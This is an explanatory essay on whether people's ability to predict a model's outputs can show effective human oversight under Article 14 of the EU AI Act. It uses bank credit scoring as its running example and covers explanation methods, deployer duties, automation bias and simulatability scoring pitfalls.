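# Testing Human Oversight of AI by Asking People to Predict the Model

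## The idea of testing oversight by prediction

Human oversight of AI means that a person supervises an AI system and has the authority to correct or overrule its outputs, or to stop it. The EU AI Act requires such oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee these systems "effectively" while they are in use, but the article sets no test for whether a given person can. One possible test comes from explainable AI, the research field that tries to make models understandable to people. Researchers show a person explanations of a model, then ask her to predict its output for a new case. If she answers correctly, she has probably learned something about the model, but it is harder to tell whether she has learned what an overseer needs.

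Bank lending is a useful example because the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance counts credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages among the high-risk uses. The model reads an applicant's income, debts and payment history and recommends lending or refusing. A loan officer reviews the recommendation before the bank acts on it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists an overseer's duties as monitoring the system, detecting malfunctions, flagging inaccurate outputs and recognising outputs that threaten fundamental rights, such as discriminatory ones. The loan officer could notice that a refusal rests on a mistyped income, or that the model turns down applicants from one district suspiciously often, and then set the recommendation aside. An officer with these duties is an overseer whether or not she also makes the lending decision. Some banks might have a clerk make the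 decision and someone else oversee the model.

### What the overseer sees

Without help, the officer has the application and the recommendation. An explanation is anything more that tells her why the model gave that output.

Feature weights are the best-known kind. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME and illustrated it with a model that diagnoses flu: LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. To find the weights, LIME makes many altered copies of the case, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most influence to the copies nearest the original. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

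L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the model under explanation, πₓ defines what counts as near the case x, L measures how badly g imitates f in that neighbourhood, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of non-zero weights. The result holds only locally. Weights that are right for one applicant may mislead about the next, which matters if a test then asks about the next. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also gives each feature an importance value for one particular prediction. For a loan it might read: missed payments, minus 40 points; steady job, plus 15.

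Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe a method called Anchor, which searches for a rule that states when the model will very probably repeat its output. The officer might read that the model nearly always refuses an applicant with three missed payments this year, whatever else is in the file. An explanation by similar examples would instead show her two earlier applicants whom the model treated as close matches and also refused.

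A bank can also show the model's internals on screen. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did this with a linear model that estimates apartment prices. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its output. The lending equivalent is a printed scorecard that gives a set number of points for each year in the same job.

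The last kind is text. For example, a language model can write that it recommends refusal because the applicant's income varies too much from month to month. This self-explanation can come before the answer (chain of thought) or after it (post hoc). *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) discussed an earlier arrangement in which one model acted and a second, trained on things people had said, explained the first model's actions. Those explanations could be plausible without being faithful to the decision. Lipton compared this to hiring and college admissions, where praise for "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A coefficient on a scorecard cannot mislead in quite this way because it is part of the model. Most of the other kinds are separate accounts of the model, so somebody has to check that they are accurate.

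### From tracing a model to predicting it

Prediction tests are older than the theory behind them. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) cites two experiments. In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues had participants predict how various models would classify unseen cases. In 2014, Piltaver and colleagues had participants derive a decision tree's output from an input.

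Lipton's 2016 essay defined simulatability more strictly. Researchers were calling models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant, and Lipton separated several meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the output in reasonable time. A scorecard with six entries meets this definition, but one with six hundred does not, even though both are the same type of model. Lipton therefore argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. The definition leaves open whether the whole model has to be small or only the calculation for a single output. An officer using a decision tree to assess one applicant follows a single path from root to leaf and may never look at most of the tree.

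*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the strict definition and limits the depth of its decision trees to satisfy it. But the definition excludes most of the systems that worry regulators. A forum post, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, objects that if a person can follow every step of a model, the model must be at or below human level. People cannot retrace a large language model's calculation, but they may be able to predict its output, since people often know what a system will do without knowing how it does it.

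Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, based their tests on that weaker demand. They complained that the field judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They argued that people want explanations when nobody can write the goal down completely. A bank, for example, may want a fair loan model but be unable to list every bias in advance. Two of the experiments they proposed ask people to simulate the model. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one, such as how much less debt would turn a loan refusal into an approval. Hase and Bansal later altered the counterfactual task so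 that participants see an edited version of the input and predict the new output, which is easier to run at scale than collecting people's own edits. Today, "counterfactual simulation" usually refers to this version.

Prediction tests are appealing partly because a researcher can mark them without ground truth, using only the model's output, which is available at once. A bank waits years to find out whether a loan was sound, and it never finds out for the applicants it refused. Human studies are still slow, and according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), some recent work replaces the participants with language models. That may help to rank explanation methods, but a bank can't learn anything about its loan officers from it.

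Doshi-Velez and Kim also sorted evaluations into three levels by how close they come to real use.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | A version for the credit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users or domain experts | The real task, or a close variant | Loan officers review actual files, and researchers count the errors they catch |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers predict whether the model will lend or refuse |
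| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A formal proxy | Researchers count the entries on the scorecard |

Both simulation tests belong to the middle level. The paper's main rule is that a claim should match the type of evaluation behind it, and "our officers can oversee this model" is a claim about real users doing their real task. If a bank gave the prediction test to its own officers instead of volunteers, it would be testing the right people, but still on a proxy task. Doshi-Velez and Kim said it was an open problem which features of the real task a simplified one has to keep.

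### Four steps from a score to effective oversight

A good score on a prediction test supports a claim about oversight only if a chain of four statements holds:

1. The law requires overseers to understand the system.
2. Understanding shows itself in correct prediction.
3. Someone who can predict the system can notice when it goes wrong.
4. Someone who can notice errors will notice them at work, and will step in.

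Article 14 requires that overseers be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, but it is unclear exactly what they have to understand. Knowing that the credit model is unreliable for self-employed people is different from knowing why it refused a particular plumber, and a test could measure one when the job requires the other. Speith and colleagues criticized the Act, while it was still a proposal, for making a general demand for understanding without accounting for who needs to understand what, and for which purpose. In their hiring example, a rejected applicant wants the reasons for one decision, while a developer may need to know whether the whole system is fair.

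People can predict a system correctly without understanding it. Speith and colleagues note that a person can learn to predict a system just by watching its inputs and outputs, as an officer might after a thousand recommendations. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) adds that even replicating a fully visible process need not bring understanding. It cites the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook. An officer adding up points on a scorecard could likewise get the right result without understanding it. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) distinguishes comprehension, knowing that something is so, from enabledness, knowing how to do or decide something. A correct prediction could draw on either.

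*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) suggests that a "functional" understanding, based only on correlations between inputs and outputs, might be enough for most users in many situations. That seems right for someone who merely uses a system, but an overseer most needs to predict the model in unusual cases, where correlations learned from ordinary ones may not hold. Understanding a model also doesn't guarantee predicting it well. An officer who understands the credit model may still guess badly about borderline applicants, where a few points decide the result.

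The gap between predicting a model and noticing its mistakes is wider, because a prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, while detecting an error means comparing that output with the ground truth or with some standard of fairness or safety. Lipton describes a model that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Anyone who knew how the model handled asthma could have predicted the lower scores. To see that it would be dangerous to use those scores to decide whom to treat first, she would also need to know some medicine and something about how the hospitals had treated these patients. Speith and colleagues point out that a person can also notice a model's mistakes without being able to predict its output. A loan officer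 can recognise an absurd approval, such as one for an applicant with no income, without having predicted it.

There is still an argument for this step. Ribeiro and colleagues hoped that people would use their own knowledge to judge an explanation and reject a prediction made for bad reasons. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME then showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. A person who has learned to predict the classifier from those words has also learned that it is broken. But anyone can see that those words are a bad reason, and few bad reasons are that obvious in lending decisions.

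An explanation may also reassure people. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, they did not predict the direction of the effect on error correction. A participant who understands a model better might be better able to correct it, or might follow it more closely because she can see how it reaches its predictions. They therefore measured separately how well participants could simulate the model, how closely they followed it and how well they caught its mistakes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) similarly separates prediction from error detection in its tests for people who decide whether to deploy advanced AI. In some tests, an expert changes an assumption and the decision-maker predicts what follows for the safety argument. In another, the decision-maker has to find an error that someone has planted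 in the argument.

An overseer who can notice an error must also be able to do something about it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, meaning that her intervention changes what happens, and epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the risk and the remedies. She also needs self-control, which includes the capacity to stay attentive, and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. A prediction test covers only part of epistemic access, because an overseer can know what the model will do without knowing which intervention would help.

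The other conditions depend largely on the workplace. An officer with a queue of files and a few seconds for each may not check them. If her bank also gives her a lending target, she has a reason to let a doubtful approval through. Sterz and colleagues describe the same role conflict in a manager who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfairness. Accountability can also discourage overrides. If every override requires a written report, an officer who suspects a mistake but cannot explain why may leave the recommendation alone. And when the model is nearly always right, automation bias develops and checking starts to feel pointless. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore calls for sustained motivation and engagement as well as understanding and control.

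A volunteer predicting outputs in a quiet room faces none of these pressures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) acknowledges that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood", though it is evident that oversight fails easily. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that evaluations measure whether overseers detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take, how much mental effort they need, and whether the situation recovers. Nearly all of these measurements require a system that goes wrong while someone is watching it.

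## What the law requires of a human overseer

Article 14 has five paragraphs. The first three set the standard and aim of human oversight, the fourth lists what overseers must be able to do, and the fifth adds a rule for biometric identification. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. In the lending example, a software firm might be the provider and the bank the deployer, though a bank that builds its own credit model is both.

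### The standard and the aim

Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The Act does not define "effectively". Sterz and colleagues read it as requiring oversight measures to reduce risk by at least some minimum amount. That minimum depends on the circumstances, and in a dispute a court would have to decide whether a particular arrangement met it.

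Paragraph 1 also applies to the system rather than to any particular overseer, so a credit model could satisfy it even if the officer using it was not paying attention. To test for compliance, a provider would run something like a usability trial, giving the model to people who resemble its future overseers and measuring how many of them can oversee it. An exam for each individual officer would belong under Article 26, which covers deployers.

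The aim of human oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph emphasises risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Overseers therefore need to catch failures that earlier testing did not remove, many of which will be unusual cases. A prediction test normally gives every case the same weight and does not measure harm. An officer could correctly predict a hundred outputs, including five refusals based on the applicant's district, and get full marks without noticing anything wrong with those five.

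Paragraph 3 requires measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a warning beside doubtful scores. It can also specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reviewer for large loans.

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate," to do five things. Sterz and colleagues note that, because of this qualifier, not every system needs every measure in full, and someone has to decide case by case. A stop button, for example, matters much more on a factory robot than on a model that scores forty loan applications a day.

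The word "enabled" means that the provider has to make oversight possible but does not have to ensure that it succeeds. A provider might argue that it has done its duty once it has handed over the interface and the manual, however overseers use them. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) reject this argument for the item on automation bias, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and that requirement means nothing if nobody checks whether the measures work. Their reading seems better, since otherwise paragraph 1 would add very little. But even on their reading, a provider does not have to guarantee that a given officer will catch a given mistake.

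### The five abilities in paragraph 4

The table splits item (a) in two because it combines understanding a system with monitoring it.

| Item | What overseers must be able to do | Ability this presupposes | Could correct prediction be evidence of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a), understanding | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations | Knowing where the system is reliable and where it is not | Partly, if the test includes cases where the system is weak |
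| (a), monitoring | Monitor its operation, and detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance | Lasting attention, and an accurate idea of normal behaviour | Partly: it can show that she knows what is normal, but not that she is paying attention |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Knowledge of one's own tendencies that survives routine work | No |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing what the output means and how much follows from it | Weakly, though it can show that she reads an explanation correctly |
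| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Independent judgement, and the willingness to act on it | No |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt | Practical skill, speed, and knowing when to act | Only of knowing when to act, and only for some systems |

The strongest support for prediction tests is in the monitoring half of item (a). Overseers must detect "unexpected performance", which requires them to have expectations about how the model will perform. An officer who predicts the credit model well has the right expectations. If a faulty update made the model refuse salaried applicants with clean records, she would probably notice within a day, while a colleague with no idea what to expect might not. But this only helps her detect departures from the model's normal behaviour. If the model has always been too harsh on applicants from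 one district, she would expect those refusals and have no reason to check them.

Bad input causes a similar problem. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14 that describes a smart insulin pump with a physical fault. The device misreads the patient's blood, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, and no doctor checks it. A doctor who knew the system well could have predicted that dose from the reading. But to catch the error, she would have to doubt the reading, perhaps because it did not fit the patient.

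Capacities and limitations are harder to test by prediction, because a limitation is usually a fact about how outputs compare with the truth. For example, the model may be wrong about self-employed people twice as often as about employees, and an officer's score for matching the model's outputs does not directly show whether she knows this. The score could come close to showing it if the researchers included plenty of self-employed applicants and she correctly predicted that a full order book would not affect the model's output, because the model has no input for one. The bank would learn almost nothing about this half of the item from a test made up of ordinary applicants.

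Forward simulation, the usual test, cannot measure over-reliance under item (b), because the participant answers before she sees the model's answer and so has no recommendation to over-rely on. It is also disputed whether the item concerns belief or behaviour. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) takes automation bias in the Act to mean overtrust, which is a belief about the system, but the item's wording, "relying or over-relying", describes behaviour. A tester concerned with overtrust might use a questionnaire, while one concerned with over-reliance would count how often officers followed bad recommendations.

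Item (c) concerns the meaning of an output. If the credit model prints 0.12, the officer needs to know whether that is a rank among applicants or a probability of default, and if it is a probability, over what period. She could learn to predict the number without knowing what it means. But the item also mentions the "interpretation tools and methods available", which include explanations such as feature weights. If officers predict the model's output better with the weights than without them, the difference, called the simulatability gain, suggests that they are reading the weights correctly, though not that the weights are accurate.

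Item (d) depends on judgement about a particular case and the freedom to act on it. Being able to predict the model helps a little. For example, if an officer finds that an applicant's income was mistyped, someone good at counterfactual simulation could tell her whether the model would have approved the applicant with the right figure, but anyone could also find out by correcting the figure and running the model again.

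How much prediction matters for item (e) depends largely on the kind of system. An overseer who can foresee a robot arm's next movement can stop it before it hits someone, so for machines that move, prediction is part of knowing when to intervene. A recital (part of the Act's explanatory preamble) reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". Prediction helps mostly with "when". An overseer who predicts well may still be unable to find the stop button or to tell which state of the machine is safe.

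AESIA's guide sorts the five items into two groups. Items (a) and (c) are about understanding the system, and (b), (d) and (e) are about the overseer's autonomy in relation to it. Nearly all the evidence a prediction test can provide is about the first group.

Paragraph 5 adds a requirement for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. This is the only place where Article 14 requires people to check every output the deployer means to act on. The two people have to compare the match with the person, and being able to predict whom the system will pick out doesn't help them do that.

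### What the list leaves out

Sterz and colleagues start from the same aim as paragraph 2, reducing risk, and set four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. On their account, the first three together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. So a bank cannot fairly blame an officer for missing a bad recommendation if it never gave her the power or the information to deal with it.

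Sterz and colleagues then compare the conditions with Article 14. The rights to override and to stop, in items (d) and (e), correspond to causal power and self-control. Understanding and interpretation, in (a) and (c), correspond to epistemic access, and awareness of automation bias relates to both epistemic access and self-control. Fitting intentions have hardly any counterpart in the Act, which regulates what people do, not what they want. Sterz and colleagues also find Article 14's list uneven, because a stop button is a very specific demand and "understand the limitations" is a very vague one. They point out that the list also omits the system's input. An officer may interpret the model's score correctly and still be misled because she mistakes after-tax income for before-tax income.

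A prediction test can assess only one of the four conditions, epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues say this can include knowing what the system is doing and what state it is in, what the risks and benefits are, how one can influence the system, what each intervention would lead to, and which of those results is best. A prediction test gives some evidence of whether overseers know what the system is doing and, if the test changes the inputs, whether they know what would follow from a corrected input. It doesn't assess whether they know the risks, the available interventions or which result is best. In some jobs, the missing knowledge is social or legal, such as knowing what counts as discrimination.

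Causal power depends on how the workplace is arranged. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", where a person seems to have influence but makes no difference. An officer whose manager quietly restores every refusal she overturns has only a pseudo-option, however well she predicts the system. A long and dull enough prediction test might reveal whether she has the self-control to stay attentive, but it would then be a test of vigilance. Intentions are the condition most clearly separate from predictive skill. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overwrites the output whenever the system ranks people of colour highly. Such a person might predict the system very accurately, and would do more damage as a result.

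On this account, effectiveness also comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the context. Sterz and colleagues do not set a threshold, so a regulator cannot take a pass mark from their definition, for prediction or anything else.

### Who owes what

Providers are responsible for the design of a system. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system in operation. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. So when a single officer suspects such a risk, somebody at the bank who can switch the model off has to hear about it.

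Article 26 concerns the competence of particular people, so a test that individual officers take fits more naturally there than under Article 14. The bank could give its officers a prediction test after their training and keep the results. These would be some evidence of competence, for the same reasons and with the same gaps as in the table, but no evidence of authority or support, which the bank has to provide itself.

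Deployers also remain free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The bank decides how many files an officer reads in a day and whether she has a lending target. A provider can recommend ten minutes per application but cannot make the bank allow that much time.

Under Article 26, a bank or other financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules of financial services law counts as having met the duty to monitor the system's operation. It keeps the system's logs as part of the records that law already requires. It must still assign competent overseers.

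### Why awareness is hard to enforce

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only one, but overseers may have others, such as algorithm aversion, which leads some people to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is demonstrably more accurate. The legislative history does little to explain the choice. The European Parliament at one stage referred to experiments and warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final recitals omit that warning.

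Laux and Ruschemeier's first complaint is that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, while the deployer controls most of its causes. Psychologists trace the bias to many things, including tiredness, workload, training, accountability and the design of the screen. The provider controls little beyond the screen and the instructions. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read a matching duty for deployers into it, because a competent overseer should know about a bias that the legislature thought worth naming.

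Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet the duty by simply putting a warning in the manual. An officer can read the warning, agree with it and go on approving whatever the model recommends. Shortening her queue might do more good, even though it would not make her more aware. They therefore argue that the Act, by limiting itself to awareness, leaves out some of the more useful remedies.

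To fine someone for a breach, a regulator would need evidence about awareness, which is a state of mind. Courts do establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases. The regulator could show that automation bias occurred and treat that as evidence that the measures had failed. But a single decision will rarely be enough, because an officer who approved a bad loan on the model's recommendation may have read the file carefully and made the same mistake on her own. Psychologists usually establish a bias from many decisions under experimental conditions, and reconstructing a bank's oversight process as an experiment would be slow and very expensive.

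A standard test for automation bias might make this cheaper one day. Laux and Ruschemeier are cautious because of the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to look for unconscious prejudice. Researchers still dispute how well its scores predict what people do, so a court may give it less weight. A prediction test would face the same objection if a bank offered it as proof of effective oversight. The bank would first have to show that officers with high scores do better at the actual work.

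Ground truth is a further difficulty, since nobody can call a decision biased without some idea of what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring example in which a provider states that its system selects every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system invites three of the women and four of the men. The women's rate of 30% is only 75% of the men's rate of 40%, so the result fails the provider's own standard. One more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer may reasonably think that the numbers are too small to show anything and let the result stand. EU non-discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's figure, because it relies more on context than on statistics. It would be very hard to prove afterwards whether she had used her judgement or merely deferred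 to the system.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only viable proof of automation bias for now. A psychologist could examine what information about automation bias the overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions. Forty approvals in ten minutes, for example, would be strong evidence of bias. For the longer term, they want the technical standards still in preparation to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the best method, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will require anything so costly.

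Stricter enforcement could also lead officers to overturn good recommendations. A provider that fears a fine for automation bias may design its system to make overseers doubtful, for instance by attaching warnings to sound outputs. This would hurt both the bank and the applicants whose loans it wrongly refused.

### When the duties apply, and to which systems

The duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety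 law already covers, such as medical devices. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 14.

If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without being subject to Article 14, and it may matter a lot whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

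The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support AI literacy, but they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A bank could not use this to excuse an incompetent overseer, because Article 26 still requires whoever oversees a high-risk system to have the necessary competence. But the change suggests that the legislature has little interest in scoring individuals.

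The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a company cannot escape the rules just by putting a person in the process, because human involvement does not change what a system is for. Laux and Ruschemeier are more worried about an exception in Article 6 of the Act. Software can escape high-risk status if its purpose is neither to take the place of an earlier human assessment nor to sway it "without proper human review", and the provider decides whether its system qualifies. Software that comments on marks a teacher has already given might be an example. If the teacher then changes the marks to match the software's comments, automation bias has affected the result, but Article 14 does not apply because the system was never high-risk.

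### Human involvement in data protection law

Data protection law already applies to many of the same decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises with safeguards, or that the person has consented to.

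An employer could try to avoid the rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces. Under the guidelines on Article 22, which the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, human oversight must be meaningful and more than a token gesture. The overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

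The EU's Court of Justice has since looked past the formal role of the human. Its SCHUFA case concerned a German credit agency whose scores lenders use. As Laux and Ruschemeier describe the ruling, what counts is whether the final decision on the loan was decisively based on the automated score, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. They infer that a bank could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be taking automated decisions under the GDPR. (SCHUFA's own scoring system, they add, is unlikely to fall under the AI Act, because it does not meet the Act's definition of an AI system.)

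In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which cases count. The Act also relaxed the general restriction on solely automated decisions, so companies may now take most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, such as telling people about the decision and letting them contest it or obtain human intervention. The strict limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

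Both laws concern who really took a particular decision, whereas Article 14 concerns whether people are in a position to oversee a system. An officer's prediction score is even less help under these two laws, because she might know exactly what the credit model will recommend and pass it on every time. The bank could count how often she departs from the recommendation, but a low figure might only mean that the model is good. It would be more convincing if the records showed that she had opened the payslips, asked an applicant about a gap in employment, and sometimes reached a different answer.

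## Forward simulation: predicting the model's next output

A person's score on a forward simulation test is the share of inputs on which her guess matches the model's output:

S = (1/n) · Σ 1[gᵢ = f(xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of test inputs, f(xᵢ) is the model's output for input xᵢ, and gᵢ is her guess. The term 1[gᵢ = f(xᵢ)] equals 1 if the guess matches the output and 0 otherwise. The score does not depend on the correct answer. If the credit model refuses an applicant who would have repaid, an officer who guessed "refuse" gets the point, even though "lend" was the correct answer.

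Researchers still score answers this way, but they do not always ask participants to predict the model. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) showed 33 participants photographs of birds, each with four explanations for four possible species, and asked them to pick the explanation for the true species. With the researchers' own explanation method, participants picked the true species on 43.4% of trials and the model's choice on 51.5%. The researchers called the second figure simulatability, although they had not asked participants to predict the model. It measures how often the explanations led participants to the model's answer, and participants might have scored differently if they had been trying to predict it.

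The simulatability gain is the score with explanations minus the score without them. If officers predict 70% of the credit model's outputs from examples alone and 78% after seeing feature weights, the gain is 8 percentage points. Some later studies also adjust the gain for how much room the starting score left for improvement. A bank that wants to know whether its officers can predict the model would look at the score, but a provider that claims its explanations make oversight possible would need to show a gain, because some models are easy to predict even without explanations.

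### Matching the model by knowing the answer

Suppose a bank tests whether a loan officer can predict its credit model's outputs, using old loans whose outcomes it now knows. The model was right about 90% of them. The officer is also right about 90% of loans, but she knows nothing about the model, so she gives her own opinion of each loan as her prediction.

If her errors are independent of the model's, she matches it with probability

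0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses this formula for the agreement expected by chance between two observers. The first product covers the loans that both judge correctly, and the second those that both get wrong. Two wrong answers to a two-way choice are always the same, so they count as a match.

| | 100 ordinary files | 100 files, half of them model errors |
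|---|---|---|
| Both right (match) | 81 | 45 |
| Model right, officer wrong (no match) | 9 | 5 |
| Model wrong, officer right (no match) | 9 | 45 |
| Both wrong (match) | 1 | 5 |
| Her score | 82% | 50% |

On the ordinary files she seems to know the model well, but her predictions matched only one of its ten errors. When the model is wrong on half the files, her score falls to 50%, no matter how well she judges loans. An officer who was always right about the loans would match all the correct outputs and none of the errors, which is also 50%. Flipping a coin would average the same score.

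Her score of 50% correctly shows that she knows nothing about the model, but she could still check it. On the ordinary files, she disagrees with the model on nine of its ten mistakes, but also on nine of its correct outputs.

People and models tend to find some of the same cases hard, so their errors are rarely independent. Geirhos and colleagues measure the overlap with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

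κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. In two of their image-recognition experiments, people and neural networks had a κ close to zero. *LAION-C* (2025), a more recent image benchmark, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45. Loan officers and credit models may not overlap to the same degree, but if they did, an officer who knew nothing about the model would see her score rise from 82% to between 85% and 90% on ordinary files, and from 50% to between 57% and 73% on the balanced files.

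Something similar happens when language models take the place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* used balanced cases, on which always giving the true label would score 50%. The language models still scored above 70% on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. To reach 70%, they must have matched at least 40% of the errors of a model whose outputs they had never seen. A score above 50% on a balanced test is therefore weak evidence that the predictor has learned about the model, unless it is compared with a score obtained without explanations.

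Some human studies do not balance their cases. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used test samples chosen so that every model classified 80% to 90% of them correctly. A participant could therefore have predicted a model's output 80% to 90% of the time just by classifying the texts correctly.

### Four controls

Hase and Bansal combined four controls to make sure that any rise in the score came from the explanations. Each control prevents a different false result.

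Hase and Bansal showed people explanations for one set of cases and tested their predictions of the model's output on another. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed giving people an input together with its explanation and asking them to predict the output, but many explanations reveal the output. The LIME display in Hase and Bansal's experiment, for example, included the output that LIME predicted for the model. If people had been tested on the cases they had seen explained, they could have scored very well by copying that output, without learning anything that applied to other cases. Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies that used the same cases for explanation and prediction.

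Separating the cases does not stop every leak. *ConSim* (2025), a method for running these tests with language models as participants, also uses fresh cases for the final predictions. Some of its experiments replace the classes' real names with labels such as "Class_1" so that the participant cannot simply do the classification itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* then tested an "explanation" that only named the class. It beat every other explanation of its type because it gave the language model the meaning of "Class_1", although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

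The comparison with unexplained examples accounts for what people learn just by watching a model. Hase and Bansal tested each person twice, before and after adding explanations to the same examples, so that they wouldn't credit the explanations with what participants had learned from the examples alone. They say no earlier evaluation had done this. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two-round design to test explanations that language models write about themselves.

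Repetition may still distort this comparison. By the second round, participants have studied the examples twice and already answered the same questions once, so their scores might rise from practice or fall from boredom. Every group in the experiment received explanations of some kind, so there was no group without them to measure these effects. Several groups' scores hardly changed between rounds, however, so practice alone probably did not add much.

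Balancing the cases by model correctness prevents people from scoring well merely because they know the true answers. The two main models in the experiment were right about 81% and 83% of the time, so a participant who knew every true answer would have predicted their outputs about that well on an ordinary sample. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct positive, incorrect positive, correct negative and incorrect negative outputs. On that sample, the same participant would score 50%, as would someone who gave the same answer every time. But the model is wrong in half the cases on a balanced test, far more often than on an ordinary sample. A bank that wanted to know how often its officers would correctly predict the model in a normal week would have to test them on a normal week's files, or weight the results to match.

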